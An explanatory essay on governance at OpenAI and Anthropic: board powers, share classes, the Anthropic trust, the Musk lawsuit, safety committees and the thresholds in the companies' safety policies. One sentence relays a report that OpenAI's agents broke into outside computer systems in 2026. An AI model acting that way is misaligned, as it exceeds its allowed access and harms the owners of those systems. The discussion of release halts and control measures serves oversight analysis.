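The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court or shareholder overruled them, but they couldn't make anyone keep working for OpenAI without him. Microsoft could offer the staff salaries and computing power. It also had a license to OpenAI's existing models, so a team that moved there wouldn't have had to start from nothing. Much of the funding Microsoft had promised OpenAI was computing capacity that it had yet to deliver.

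The employees also had a share sale to protect. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the deal in doubt. Nobody knows how many employees signed mainly for this reason.

Their threat resembles the assurance game described earlier. An employee who quit alone would have given up a good job and achieved little. But if most colleagues were leaving, staying meant working for a nearly empty company whose shares were worth little. Once several hundred people had signed, signing was the safe choice even for someone with doubts. Some employees later told Business Insider that they had never much wanted to work at Microsoft, so the mass departure might not have happened, but the directors could find out only by risking the company.

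According to the employees' letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". That was a defensible reading of the charter, since the nonprofit existed to make AI go well, not to keep a business alive. But the company's destruction would have sent most of its researchers to Microsoft, which no nonprofit controlled, so even a director who cared only about the mission had a good reason to give in.

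### Safety, candor or a botched dismissal

Shear wrote on the Monday that the board had not dismissed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, although many people had at first assumed that the directors thought he was moving too fast. In a summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the law firm WilmerHale, which carried out the outside review, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents, but it worked for the board that had replaced the old one, and OpenAI never published the full report.

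The evidence for a dispute over candor is stronger. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said Altman hadn't told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He testified in October 2025 that much of his material had come from Murati. These accusations come from people who fell out with Altman, but they fit the board's original statement, and Murati had no obvious reason to help the directors build a case.

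Candor and safety are hard to separate here, because a chief executive who misleads the board can prevent it from overseeing safety, even if they agree about every risk.

The directors also handled the dismissal badly. WilmerHale criticized them for acting without a full inquiry, without warning important partners, and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever himself called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. Toner argued that Altman would have tried to undermine the directors if he had heard about their plans. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why they published no examples once he knew. A documented case might have kept Murati and Sutskever on their side, and without those two the staff's revolt would have been weaker. Microsoft's offer and the share sale would still have given staff reasons to support Altman. Toner and McCauley later concluded in *The Economist*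 that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

### The restructuring of October 2025

Investors disliked the limit on their returns, and OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 under pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. The restructuring it completed that October left the nonprofit in control.

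| | Before October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investors' returns | Limited, with the excess going to the nonprofit | Ordinary shares without a limit |
| The nonprofit's financial claim | Everything above the limits | About 26% of the shares, then worth $130 billion, and a right to more if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years |
| Microsoft's claim | A limited share of profits | Roughly 27% of the shares |
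| Who governs the company | The nonprofit's own board | A separate board, which the nonprofit appoints |

The figure for the Foundation's stake comes from CalMatters (2025), and the figure for Microsoft's comes from the San Mateo Daily Journal. Employees and other investors got the remaining 47%. Later funding rounds have diluted the Foundation's and Microsoft's stakes.

Whether the nonprofit made a good bargain depends on how much OpenAI comes to be worth. Call the most that investors could have received under the old limits K, and the company's value V. Under the old rules, the nonprofit would have received V − K if V was above K, and nothing otherwise. It now gets 0.26V, ignoring dilution and the right to extra shares. This is better for the nonprofit if V is below K/0.74, or about 1.35K. OpenAI has never published K, but suppose it was $1 trillion. If the company were worth $1.25 trillion,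 the nonprofit would have $325 billion instead of $250 billion. At $10 trillion, it would have $2.6 trillion instead of $9 trillion. The nonprofit therefore gave up most of its claim in the case the founders designed the limit for, in which AGI produces enormous wealth.

### What the attorneys general obtained

Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She and her Californian colleague agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for a set of promises. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has the most detail:

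- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. It does this through a special class of shares, Class N, which it keeps unless its own board decides to give them up.
- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or its main assets, or let other shareholders vote on directors.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
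- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, the loss of its right to appoint directors, or a move out of the state.
- The company reports publicly on its mission every year, and its senior managers meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

The rule on safety is stricter than the balancing that Delaware law requires of other public benefit corporations. At OpenAI, a director may not argue that a safety delay would cost too much. She can still argue for speed and vote for a release if she believes that a less careful rival would otherwise win, because the mission is to make sure that AGI benefits humanity.

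The company can also raise money, sign computing contracts and start training runs without the approvals on California's list, although those decisions largely set its pace. The 21 days' notice does not let the attorney general block a transaction himself, but it gives him time to go to court. The nonprofit must pay for any outside experts he hires to review the transaction.

### The committee that can stop a release

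A committee of the Foundation's board has a narrower power that could matter more in ordinary times. OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, shortly after the resignations of Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led a team working on how to control very capable AI. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman had dismantled that team weeks before. He then joined the new committee with three other directors (OpenAI, 2024), which meant the chief executive was helping to supervise his own decisions. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Kolter had joined the board in August, when OpenAI said his research focused mainly on AI safety.

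The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board, but he may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives the same information as its directors, so managers can't easily withhold information from him without also withholding it from the whole board.

The agreements with the two states explicitly cover halting a release, but not halting a training run or internal use. The committee also oversees safety practices in "model development", which a determined chair could read broadly enough to include both. On the narrower reading, the committee could stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model but could not stop the company's researchers from using it to build the next one.

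There is no public record of the committee halting anything. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether it ever had, because its proceedings are confidential. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* doesn't mention the committee. The committee may have insisted on the decision, agreed with it, or never had to vote. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that the committee has the final say on releases, and that Kolter had not commented publicly on that year's safety incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside computer systems.

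Confidentiality makes it easier for managers to speak openly to the committee. It also means outsiders can't tell a strong committee that rarely needs its veto from a weak one that would never use it. OpenAI could publish how many times the committee has asked for changes or delays without revealing anything about the models.

### Two boards with mostly the same people

For most of the new structure's first year, its two boards had almost the same members. The former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and explained his decision in a post, Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*. A reader commenting on it counted nine people who sat on both boards, including Altman and Taylor. Until then, Kolter had been the only director who did not sit on both. The count is unofficial, but it agrees with OpenAI's announcements.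 For example, 康 (2026), *OpenAI 董事會迎金融界雙雄 強化 AI 應用與治理*, reported that David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined both boards in July. Dina (2026), *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, linked their appointment to a possible listing in 2027.

Delaware had given the OpenAI Foundation a year from the restructuring to have at least two directors who serve only on its board. Christiano became the second about seven weeks before the deadline. He also joined the safety committee, and the Foundation made him a non-voting observer on the company's board.

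He is an unusually independent choice. He led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021, founded a nonprofit that works on the same problem, and owns no OpenAI shares. In his statement he put the risk of catastrophe at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and wrote that no developer, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He added that outsiders should judge OpenAI by behavior they can verify. But he has only one vote, and some readers doubted that the committee had much power.

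Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no sign that it had ever made the company follow its values. He might count the directors' failed attempt in 2023 as further evidence. The overlap between the boards has some benefit, since directors who sit on both know the business well. But they must balance several interests in most matters on the company's board, and serve the mission alone on the Foundation's. California requires them to take yearly training on the difference, which the company's own compliance chief provides with outside lawyers.

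The Foundation has begun to hire its own managers. Wojciech Zaremba, who heads its AI safety work, co-founded OpenAI, according to CNA's *OpenAI's nonprofit arm names leaders, plans to spend at least $1 billion*. He knows the technology, but a board wanting a second opinion on OpenAI's tests would do better to ask people who have never worked there.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that it had betrayed its charitable purpose. He had given the nonprofit $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. Two claims against OpenAI and its leaders went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, according to Jam Broadcasting's *What to know about the Elon Musk v Sam Altman trial*. The first, breach of charitable trust, alleged that they had used his gifts for something other than the promised charity. The second was unjust enrichment. Musk also accused Microsoft of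 aiding the breach. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the restructuring and send money back to the nonprofit. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) puts the sum at more than $130 billion.

The case ended on 18 May without a ruling on any of this. The law gave Musk three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, as The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains. He filed the federal case in August 2024, so the first claim failed if the harm came before August 2021, and the second if it came before August 2022. He said he didn't understand what was happening until 2023. The jury took about 90 minutes to find that he had known by 2021. Its verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the case.

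Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His company xAI pursued an appeal there in the summer in a separate case about trade secrets, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

Some of the evidence still matters for understanding how the nonprofit worked, because it shows that the people meant to guard the mission had personal ties and ambitions that no rule about shareholdings would catch. Brockman wrote in his diary in 2017 that he didn't want to promise to remain a nonprofit, since it would be a lie if they switched to a for-profit form three months later. Musk was also willing to give up the pure nonprofit form, and proposed in early 2018 to take a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or to fold OpenAI into Tesla. Gold and Delouya report that Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023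 and the mother of four of Musk's children, passed him information about OpenAI after he left.

Law professors Daniel Hemel and John Coates testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm, which had created about $200 billion of value for the nonprofit, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Their testimony is a good answer to the charge that somebody stole the charity's money, but it doesn't settle whether the charity can still restrain the business.

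The time limits make it hard to enforce a charity's mission in court. A charity can drift from its mission over many years, so a donor who sues at the first step can't yet show much harm, but may be too late after waiting for the harm to become obvious. Few private people can bring such a case at all, so enforcement falls mostly to the two attorneys general.

### If the board tried again

Suppose that in 2027 the Foundation's directors conclude that the chief executive has hidden a failed safety test. They can't dismiss him themselves, because the company's board employs him. If the unofficial count is right and both boards decide by simple majority, six of the Foundation's eleven directors have to agree. Kolter and Christiano would need four others, all of whom also sit on the company's board. Those four would lose the company board's vote by five to four, or tie if the chief executive didn't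 vote. The Foundation would first have to use its power to replace some of the company's directors, and the new board could dismiss him the same day.

The dismissal would probably survive a lawsuit. Hiding a test is a safety matter, so the directors could ignore the effect on the share price. Delaware is entitled to advance notice of significant changes in governance. Replacing several directors might count as such a change, and the notice would give the chief executive's allies time to organize.

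After that the board would face the same question as in 2023, whether the staff would stay. OpenAI now has thousands of employees, too many to move to a rival over a weekend, but losing a hundred leading researchers might be enough to cripple it. Microsoft would again be a natural place for them to go. According to Fortune (2025), it keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until an outside panel verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first. But OpenAI has also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, which gives Microsoft a strong reason not to ruin it.

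After another dismissal, OpenAI would run short of money sooner than in 2023, because it loses billions of dollars a quarter and needs new funding. Investors could wait until the board gave way. If the dismissal cut OpenAI's value by 20% from $1.25 trillion, the Foundation's stake of a little over a fifth would lose more than $50 billion, all of it meant for charity. The Foundation's directors would have to decide that removing the chief executive was worth that much to the mission.

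They would have a better chance than their predecessors if they published the evidence on the first day and had a successor whom the researchers respected. Support from an attorney general would also help, but they might well lose if most of the staff thought the chief executive was right. It would be safer for the safety committee to block the model in question and explain why. Few employees would resign over one late release, and a chief executive who defied the committee would give the board a much clearer reason to dismiss him.

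## Anthropic: a trust, a founders' share and public shareholders

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020, three years before OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Sam Altman. At Anthropic, a trust elects four of the seven directors. The founders control the other three seats and nearly everything else that shareholders vote on. Employees vote on a few matters, and their votes could decide a dispute between the founders and the trust. Investors who bought shares in the November 2026 listing can't outvote any of these groups. Anthropic told investors that the arrangement has no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News.

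### Five classes of shares

An ordinary share gives its owner both a vote and a claim on the company's profits, but Anthropic has separated the two. The table draws on Anthropic's prospectus and on Financial Express, which reviewed the amended version in November.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, the founders and other shareholders | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them | Yes |
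| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes, the same as Class A |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing the four "Class T directors" | No |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company that the seven founders own | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

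General matters include mergers, shareholders' proposals and the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against treating the powers of the T and F shares as percentages of one vote. The founders' share is enough to win ordinary votes, but it carries no vote on the trust's four seats.

Issuing more Class A shares doesn't reduce the founders' 50.1%. Judging by their reported holdings, the founders also own roughly a seventh of the Class A shares, so they have about 57% of the general vote when they agree. Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the founders' share in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Palantir, a data company, has a special share class that keeps its three founders' votes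 at just under half.

If Amazon or Google sells Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally convert to Class A and gain votes, which dilutes the votes of other Class A holders but not those of the founders. Lichtenberg reports that the shares in Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund are also Class N. If the fund held voting shares, management would have another block of votes.

On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, employees get Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so an employee who plans to keep all her shares would get hardly any. The class expires when the founders' share does.

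### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the trust's special share in 2023, at the end of a funding round. The company explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors to balance profit and public benefit properly when a decision would have consequences far beyond Anthropic. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as a "purpose trust", which serves a stated aim. Most trusts instead look after money for particular people.

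It has places for five trustees, who may have no financial stake in Anthropic. The founders took part in choosing the first five, as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, notes. Since then the sitting trustees have chosen new ones in consultation with the company. Only one of the original five, Neil "Buddy" Shah, was still there in October 2026. Lichtenberg lists the trustees at that point:

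- Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a research institute.
- Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security and joined in October.

The remaining seat was vacant. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had also joined the trust since 2023 but was no longer listed.

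The trust began with one of five board seats and was to get a second and then a third as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an online post about the old charter, the third seat was due on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. A reader of the post worked out that Anthropic had passed $6 billion by late 2024. If so, and if the board had made its determination promptly, the trust could have filled a majority of the seats from about the middle of 2025. Anthropic did not announce that the trust's appointees were a majority until April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined the board. Either the board was slow to make its determination or the trustees were slow to appoint directors.

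Even now, the trust's side has a majority of only four to three, so it loses if a single Class T director sides with the founders' three. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, reviewed the trust's position in 2026 and answered "Kinda" to the question of whether it really elects most of the board. thezvi also calls one of the seats "trickier" than the others.

The trustees have few other powers. Popular AI reports that Anthropic's prospectus rules out any authority for them over daily management or strategy. The 2023 charter entitled them to advance notice of certain important board actions. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. Both accounts can be right if the trust has to consent to a few structural changes, such as a change to its own powers, but can't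 veto a product. Nobody has pointed to a veto over releases, which would be a far bigger power.

### Who can overrule the trust

Delaware law normally gives a class of shareholders its own vote on any charter change that would weaken its rights. The founders therefore couldn't use their 50.1% to take away the trust's seats unless the charter made an exception, and Anthropic's charter has had one from the beginning. The company said in 2023 that the trust was an experiment and that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent.

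The exception worried some of the people who most wanted the trust to work. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that because shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, on terms nobody outside the company had seen, Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything they disliked. In June 2026 Fortune (2026) described a paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but also complained that a supermajority of investors could end the trust.

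The listing seems to have given this power to the founders and employees, who on thezvi's reading can now overrule the trust if they act together. Public investors can't abolish the trust to get a faster release, which is an improvement. But founders and employees have far more money at stake than most investors, and they are the people whose work the trust is supposed to check. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* predicted that pressure for profit would come from insiders like these, and Anthropic has given them a legal way to apply it.

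The charity rule complicates that prediction, because the employees with the most Class E votes are the ones who have promised to give the most away. They may care more than their colleagues about Anthropic's mission, but they may also want the share price to stay high for the sake of the causes they support.

### How long the founders' share lasts

Each founder who remains in Founder LLC, including Dario Amodei, has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and the majority decides. With seven members, four can direct 50.1% of the votes, and two could do so if the group shrank to three.

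A founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The share starts to expire when no more than two founders "or their successors" remain. Lichtenberg reports that the number has to stay below three for 90 days, while the Los Angeles Times reports that the arrangement continues for about three years after the number falls below three. These reports are consistent if the 90 days start a long transition period, which The Straits Times also mentions. The mention of successors matters more than the exact number of days, because the share could outlast all seven founders if departing founders can hand over their place.

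Once it has gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, according to KSL. Companies used to adopt staggered boards like this to stop hostile takeovers, because a buyer who wins one election gets only a third of the seats. Anthropic's Class T share would be a further obstacle to a buyer because it has no expiry date. Shareholders could elect only three of seven directors even after the founders had left. The employees' votes would also have expired, and with them the power, described by thezvi, to overrule the trust.

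Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share passing to someone who isn't committed to its mission. The directors would still have to follow the charter's rules on public benefit. But the law on public benefit corporations sets such a low standard that a new owner who chose most of the directors could probably get around those rules easily.

### The safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Narasimhan's experience as head of the drug company Novartis is useful here because drug companies routinely spend years testing a product they want to sell, and sometimes abandon it at the end. But neither man is a specialist in AI, so they depend on what Anthropic's staff and outside testers tell them.

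It isn't clear whether the committee, or even the full board, makes the final decision on a release. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board on such questions. Anthropic had earlier said that the board was responsible for approving new frontier models. Under the company's safety policy, the chief executive and one other officer usually make the final judgement on a risk assessment. OpenAI's safety committee, which can halt a release, has more formal power.

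Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because one holder, the trust, elects most of its board. Such companies don't need a majority of independent directors, and managers may sit on the committees that set executives' pay and nominate directors. Anthropic uses only the exemption for the nominating committee. Most of its directors are independent, as are all the members of its audit and pay committees. But Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, the chair of its board and the chief executive's sister, sits on the committee that handles nominations and governance. The trust is meant to be independent of management, yet its control of the board allows a manager to sit on a committee that Nasdaq would otherwise reserve for independent directors. The practical effect may be small, because the trust still elects its own four directors.

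### If shareholders want a faster release

Suppose Anthropic holds back a finished model in 2027, the share price falls by a third, and every Class A holder outside the founding group wants the model released. Those holders would lose, because they would have only about 43% of the general vote.

Shareholders who want faster releases would gain little even if they won a vote, because they could only pass a resolution asking the board to hurry. They can't remove the trust's directors, and the founders' share determines who fills the other seats. A takeover bid or a lawsuit would very likely fail.

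Management wins this dispute easily, so Anthropic's chief executive can't honestly tell the public that shareholders forced him to release a model. Under the same rules, shareholders who thought he was going too fast would also lose. Founders and employees could still decide to hurry because their own shares had lost a third of their value, and the charter doesn't protect the company from that.

### If the trustees want a new chief executive

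Suppose instead that the trustees learn that Dario Amodei has hidden a failed safety test. They can't dismiss him themselves, so they have to work through the board.

1. The trustees have to agree. If they decide by majority and one place is still empty, three of the four must be in favor.
2. All four Class T directors have to vote for dismissal, assuming that the founders' three directors don't. One defection is enough to stop it, even if Amodei doesn't vote, because the result is then a tie.
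3. If one of the four refuses, the trust can remove that director and elect someone else.
4. The board dismisses Amodei as chief executive. He stays on as a director, because the founders' share elected him and the trust has no power over that seat.

The trustees have some advantages that OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023. None of them works for the company or sits on its board, so they can discuss the matter without the chief executive in the room. Anthropic also has enough cash to survive a long dispute, while OpenAI's board had to worry about the next funding round.

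What happens afterwards is much less certain. The founders could fill their three seats with Amodei's allies, but that wouldn't bring him back. To reverse the decision, they would need the employees' help to overrule the trust, and their success would depend largely on how large a majority they needed and how fast they could hold the vote. Michael Hiltzik of the Los Angeles Times counts a clash between trustees and founders among the murkier parts of the structure. Amodei might lose his own vote in Founder LLC if the board dismissed him for cause, but perhaps not if it dismissed him over a disagreement about strategy.

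The trust would probably win on the first day, but within a week it would need the staff's support. OpenAI's employees had no vote in 2023 but won by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat and would also have votes. Proof of a hidden safety test would be a much better reason to give them than a general loss of confidence.

### If the founders fall out

Suppose Amodei wants to accept a merger and four of the other founders don't. The four decide how to vote the founders' share, and the merger fails if it needs shareholders' approval. At Meta, by contrast, no group of colleagues can outvote Mark Zuckerberg. But the founders' vote covers only shareholder matters, so if the same four objected to a training run, Founder LLC would give them no way to stop it. They would have to persuade Amodei or the board.

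If the founders can't reach a majority, their share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. For example, if one founder has left, the remaining six split three to three, and Class A holders favor a proposal by 55% to 45%, then the founders' 50.1% also splits 55 to 45 and the proposal passes. The founders' own Class A shares would largely cancel out, so the other shareholders would decide the outcome. A deadlock is the only situation in which public shareholders can decide a vote. This gives the founders a strong reason to compromise, although a faction that expects public shareholders' support might prefer to hold out for a tie.

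If five founders left to start another company, as all seven once left OpenAI, the founders' share would begin to expire unless successors took their places. The employees' votes would expire with it, which would help the trust because it would keep its four seats. What counts as "cause" in the prospectus is open to argument, and this would matter if four founders tried to expel the other three.

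### Public shareholders without a voice

Anthropic argues that its founders need protection from the market because its mission may conflict with shareholders' interests over the short, medium or long term. In the prospectus, it calls the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also says it has declined to build image and video generators, which would have sold well, to keep computing power for research and safety. Anthropic gave up revenue by doing this, but a company that had decided to concentrate on business customers would do the same.

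Hiltzik complains that public shareholders have no say in how the company is run, so they can do nothing if management isn't up to the job. He is right about the rules, but the investors knew them when they bought. Companies with several share classes haven't been bad investments either. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter of the University of Florida showing that since 1980, technology companies of this kind beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of the most promising companies can insist on extra votes, so the figures don't show that the votes caused the better returns.

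Shareholders' lack of say is a minor problem for anyone mainly worried about safety, because many shareholders would use their say to ask for more revenue. The people a disaster would harm have no vote either, and only the trust exists partly for their benefit.

### Trustees who aren't AI specialists

thezvi thinks that the trust looks like a body for good governance and not like one for AI safety. The list of trustees supports him. Anthropic describes the trust as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, yet none of the four trustees in October was known mainly for work on AI safety. The first five did include such a person. He was Paul Christiano, who left in 2024 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI's nonprofit therefore has two directors who specialize in making AI safe, and Anthropic's trust has none.

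The trustees have to recognize when a director has accepted a weak safety case, but neither they nor the directors they have chosen are specialists. A defender can say that the trustees' job is to choose directors, and that Bernanke knows more about making decisions in a crisis than most AI researchers do. A physicist can also follow a technical argument. The trust could fix much of this lack of expertise by giving its empty seat to someone who has tested frontier models.

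### Founders who judge themselves

The seven founders also limit each other less than their number suggests. They have worked together for years, two of them are siblings, and all seven have most of their wealth in the same shares. The Straits Times describes them as united since they started the company. Their unity is reassuring for stability, but nobody knows whether four of them would ever vote against Amodei on something he cared about.

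The founders helped to choose the first trustees, Anthropic helps to choose new ones, and the founders can overrule the trustees if enough of the staff agree. Frazier calls the reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thinks the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help to preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The best reply to that doubt is that the founders didn't have to create a trust. Unlike Zuckerberg and Musk, they gave control of a majority of board seats to people they can't dismiss on their own.

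The trust is not publicly known to have ever opposed management. Anthropic describes it as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI", but its only visible actions have been appointments. When Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, left the trust, Anthropic published a statement in which he praised its leaders' commitment to safety. Trustees and managers may have agreed so far, or the trustees may have objected in private and prevailed. The delay to training that Anthropic announced on 30 November doesn't show which is true, because management presented the decision as its own.

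The trust will have the most freedom once the founders have left and their share has expired. If very capable AI arrives anywhere near as soon as Amodei expects, the trustees will face their most important decisions while the founders and employees can still overrule them.

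## Safety policies and the record of pauses and releases

When a company's leaders adopt a safety policy, they don't yet know what they will have to give up to keep it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, reports that Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped training and held back models, but mostly for reasons they hadn't foreseen in their written policies.

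### From a threshold to a halt

To bind a leader in advance, a policy needs a capability threshold, a test for it, a safeguard that the threshold calls for, someone who decides, and a consequence if the safeguard isn't ready. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) has all five. For cyberattacks they work like this:

1. A model counts as "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A lower level, "High", covers models that make existing kinds of attack much easier to carry out on a large scale.
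2. Automated tests give a first result. If it isn't clear enough, experts look more closely. The final call rests on judgement as well as scores.
3. A High model needs strong safeguards before release. A Critical model needs them during development too.
4. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI managers, makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects it.
5. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model, it must "halt further development".

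Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means making as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise make in two. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9 (three times the computing, used three times as efficiently), a year at double speed multiplies it by 81, not 18.

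In July Anthropic clarified that the threshold is crossed only if progress actually speeds up, not if AI tools just make up for a slowdown that would otherwise have happened. METR's November finding about Anthropic's doubled pace seems very similar to this threshold. But Anthropic itself decides whether the threshold has been crossed, and it also considers whether progress is likely to accelerate further.

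OpenAI's Critical level for AI that improves itself requires either a research agent better than any human scientist or several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed. The two companies measure progress differently, but Anthropic's threshold seems easier to reach. Once it is reached, however, Anthropic promises only reports, monitoring and security research, while OpenAI promises to stop development at its Critical level.

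### Who can approve a release

| Company | Who decides | Who else has a say | How rivals' conduct enters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the trust hear afterwards, but must approve if the argument about rivals plays a major role | Anthropic may argue that other companies' systems pose similar risks anyway |
| OpenAI | The company's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The Foundation's safety committee oversees decisions and can halt a release | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones |
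| Google DeepMind | Internal councils | Depends on the case | Google may take account of whether other developers adopt similar rules |
| Meta | Senior managers, after an internal review | Nobody outside management | The top threshold covers only models that would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible |

The first two rows follow the Anthropic and OpenAI documents named above. The other two describe the frameworks Google and Meta published in 2025, which either company may have revised since. All four companies have some way to take rivals into account. Meta does so in the threshold itself, because a model that can do no more than a rival's isn't unique.

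Anthropic's rule about board approval looks like the strongest check in the table, but it depends on someone judging whether the argument about rivals played a "major role". The policy leaves its interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who would otherwise decide alone. The board and the trust also approve the Risk Report that Anthropic publishes every three to six months, rather than each new model. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

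OpenAI has added steps since its 2025 framework. Its November post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes three stages (research, use by staff, and release), with a safety review before a model moves to the next one. This is an improvement because a dangerous model can do harm long before release. The post is less definite about who does the reviewing. It says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the Foundation's committee, but it doesn't say how often this happens.

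Anthropic's policy also recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers have internal controls that stop even their chief executive from getting around the rules on how staff may use models. This is the most direct limit on a leader in these documents, but Anthropic lists it as advice to the industry, and no company seems to have promised to follow it in full.

### Why promises weaken when they become expensive

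Suppose keeping a promise would harm a company by an amount C, and openly breaking it would do harm B through lost trust, resignations and lawsuits. A leader who cared only about these harms would keep the promise as long as C was less than B. But the leader could also change the policy first. If that would do harm A, and A is less than B, the leader would keep the promise only while C was less than A.

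For example, suppose breaking the promise would cost the company $10 billion and amending it would cost $2 billion. The company would accept a delay that costs $1 billion. But it would amend the promise to avoid a delay that costs $8 billion, roughly what a quarter without growth would cost Anthropic in sales, even though breaking the promise would cost more than the delay. How hard a policy is to change therefore matters at least as much as how badly a breach would hurt the company.

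Anthropic's board must approve changes to its safety policy after consulting the trust, and the company must publish them by the day they take effect. Anthropic still issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some tightened the rules. The 29 April version, for instance, let the trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

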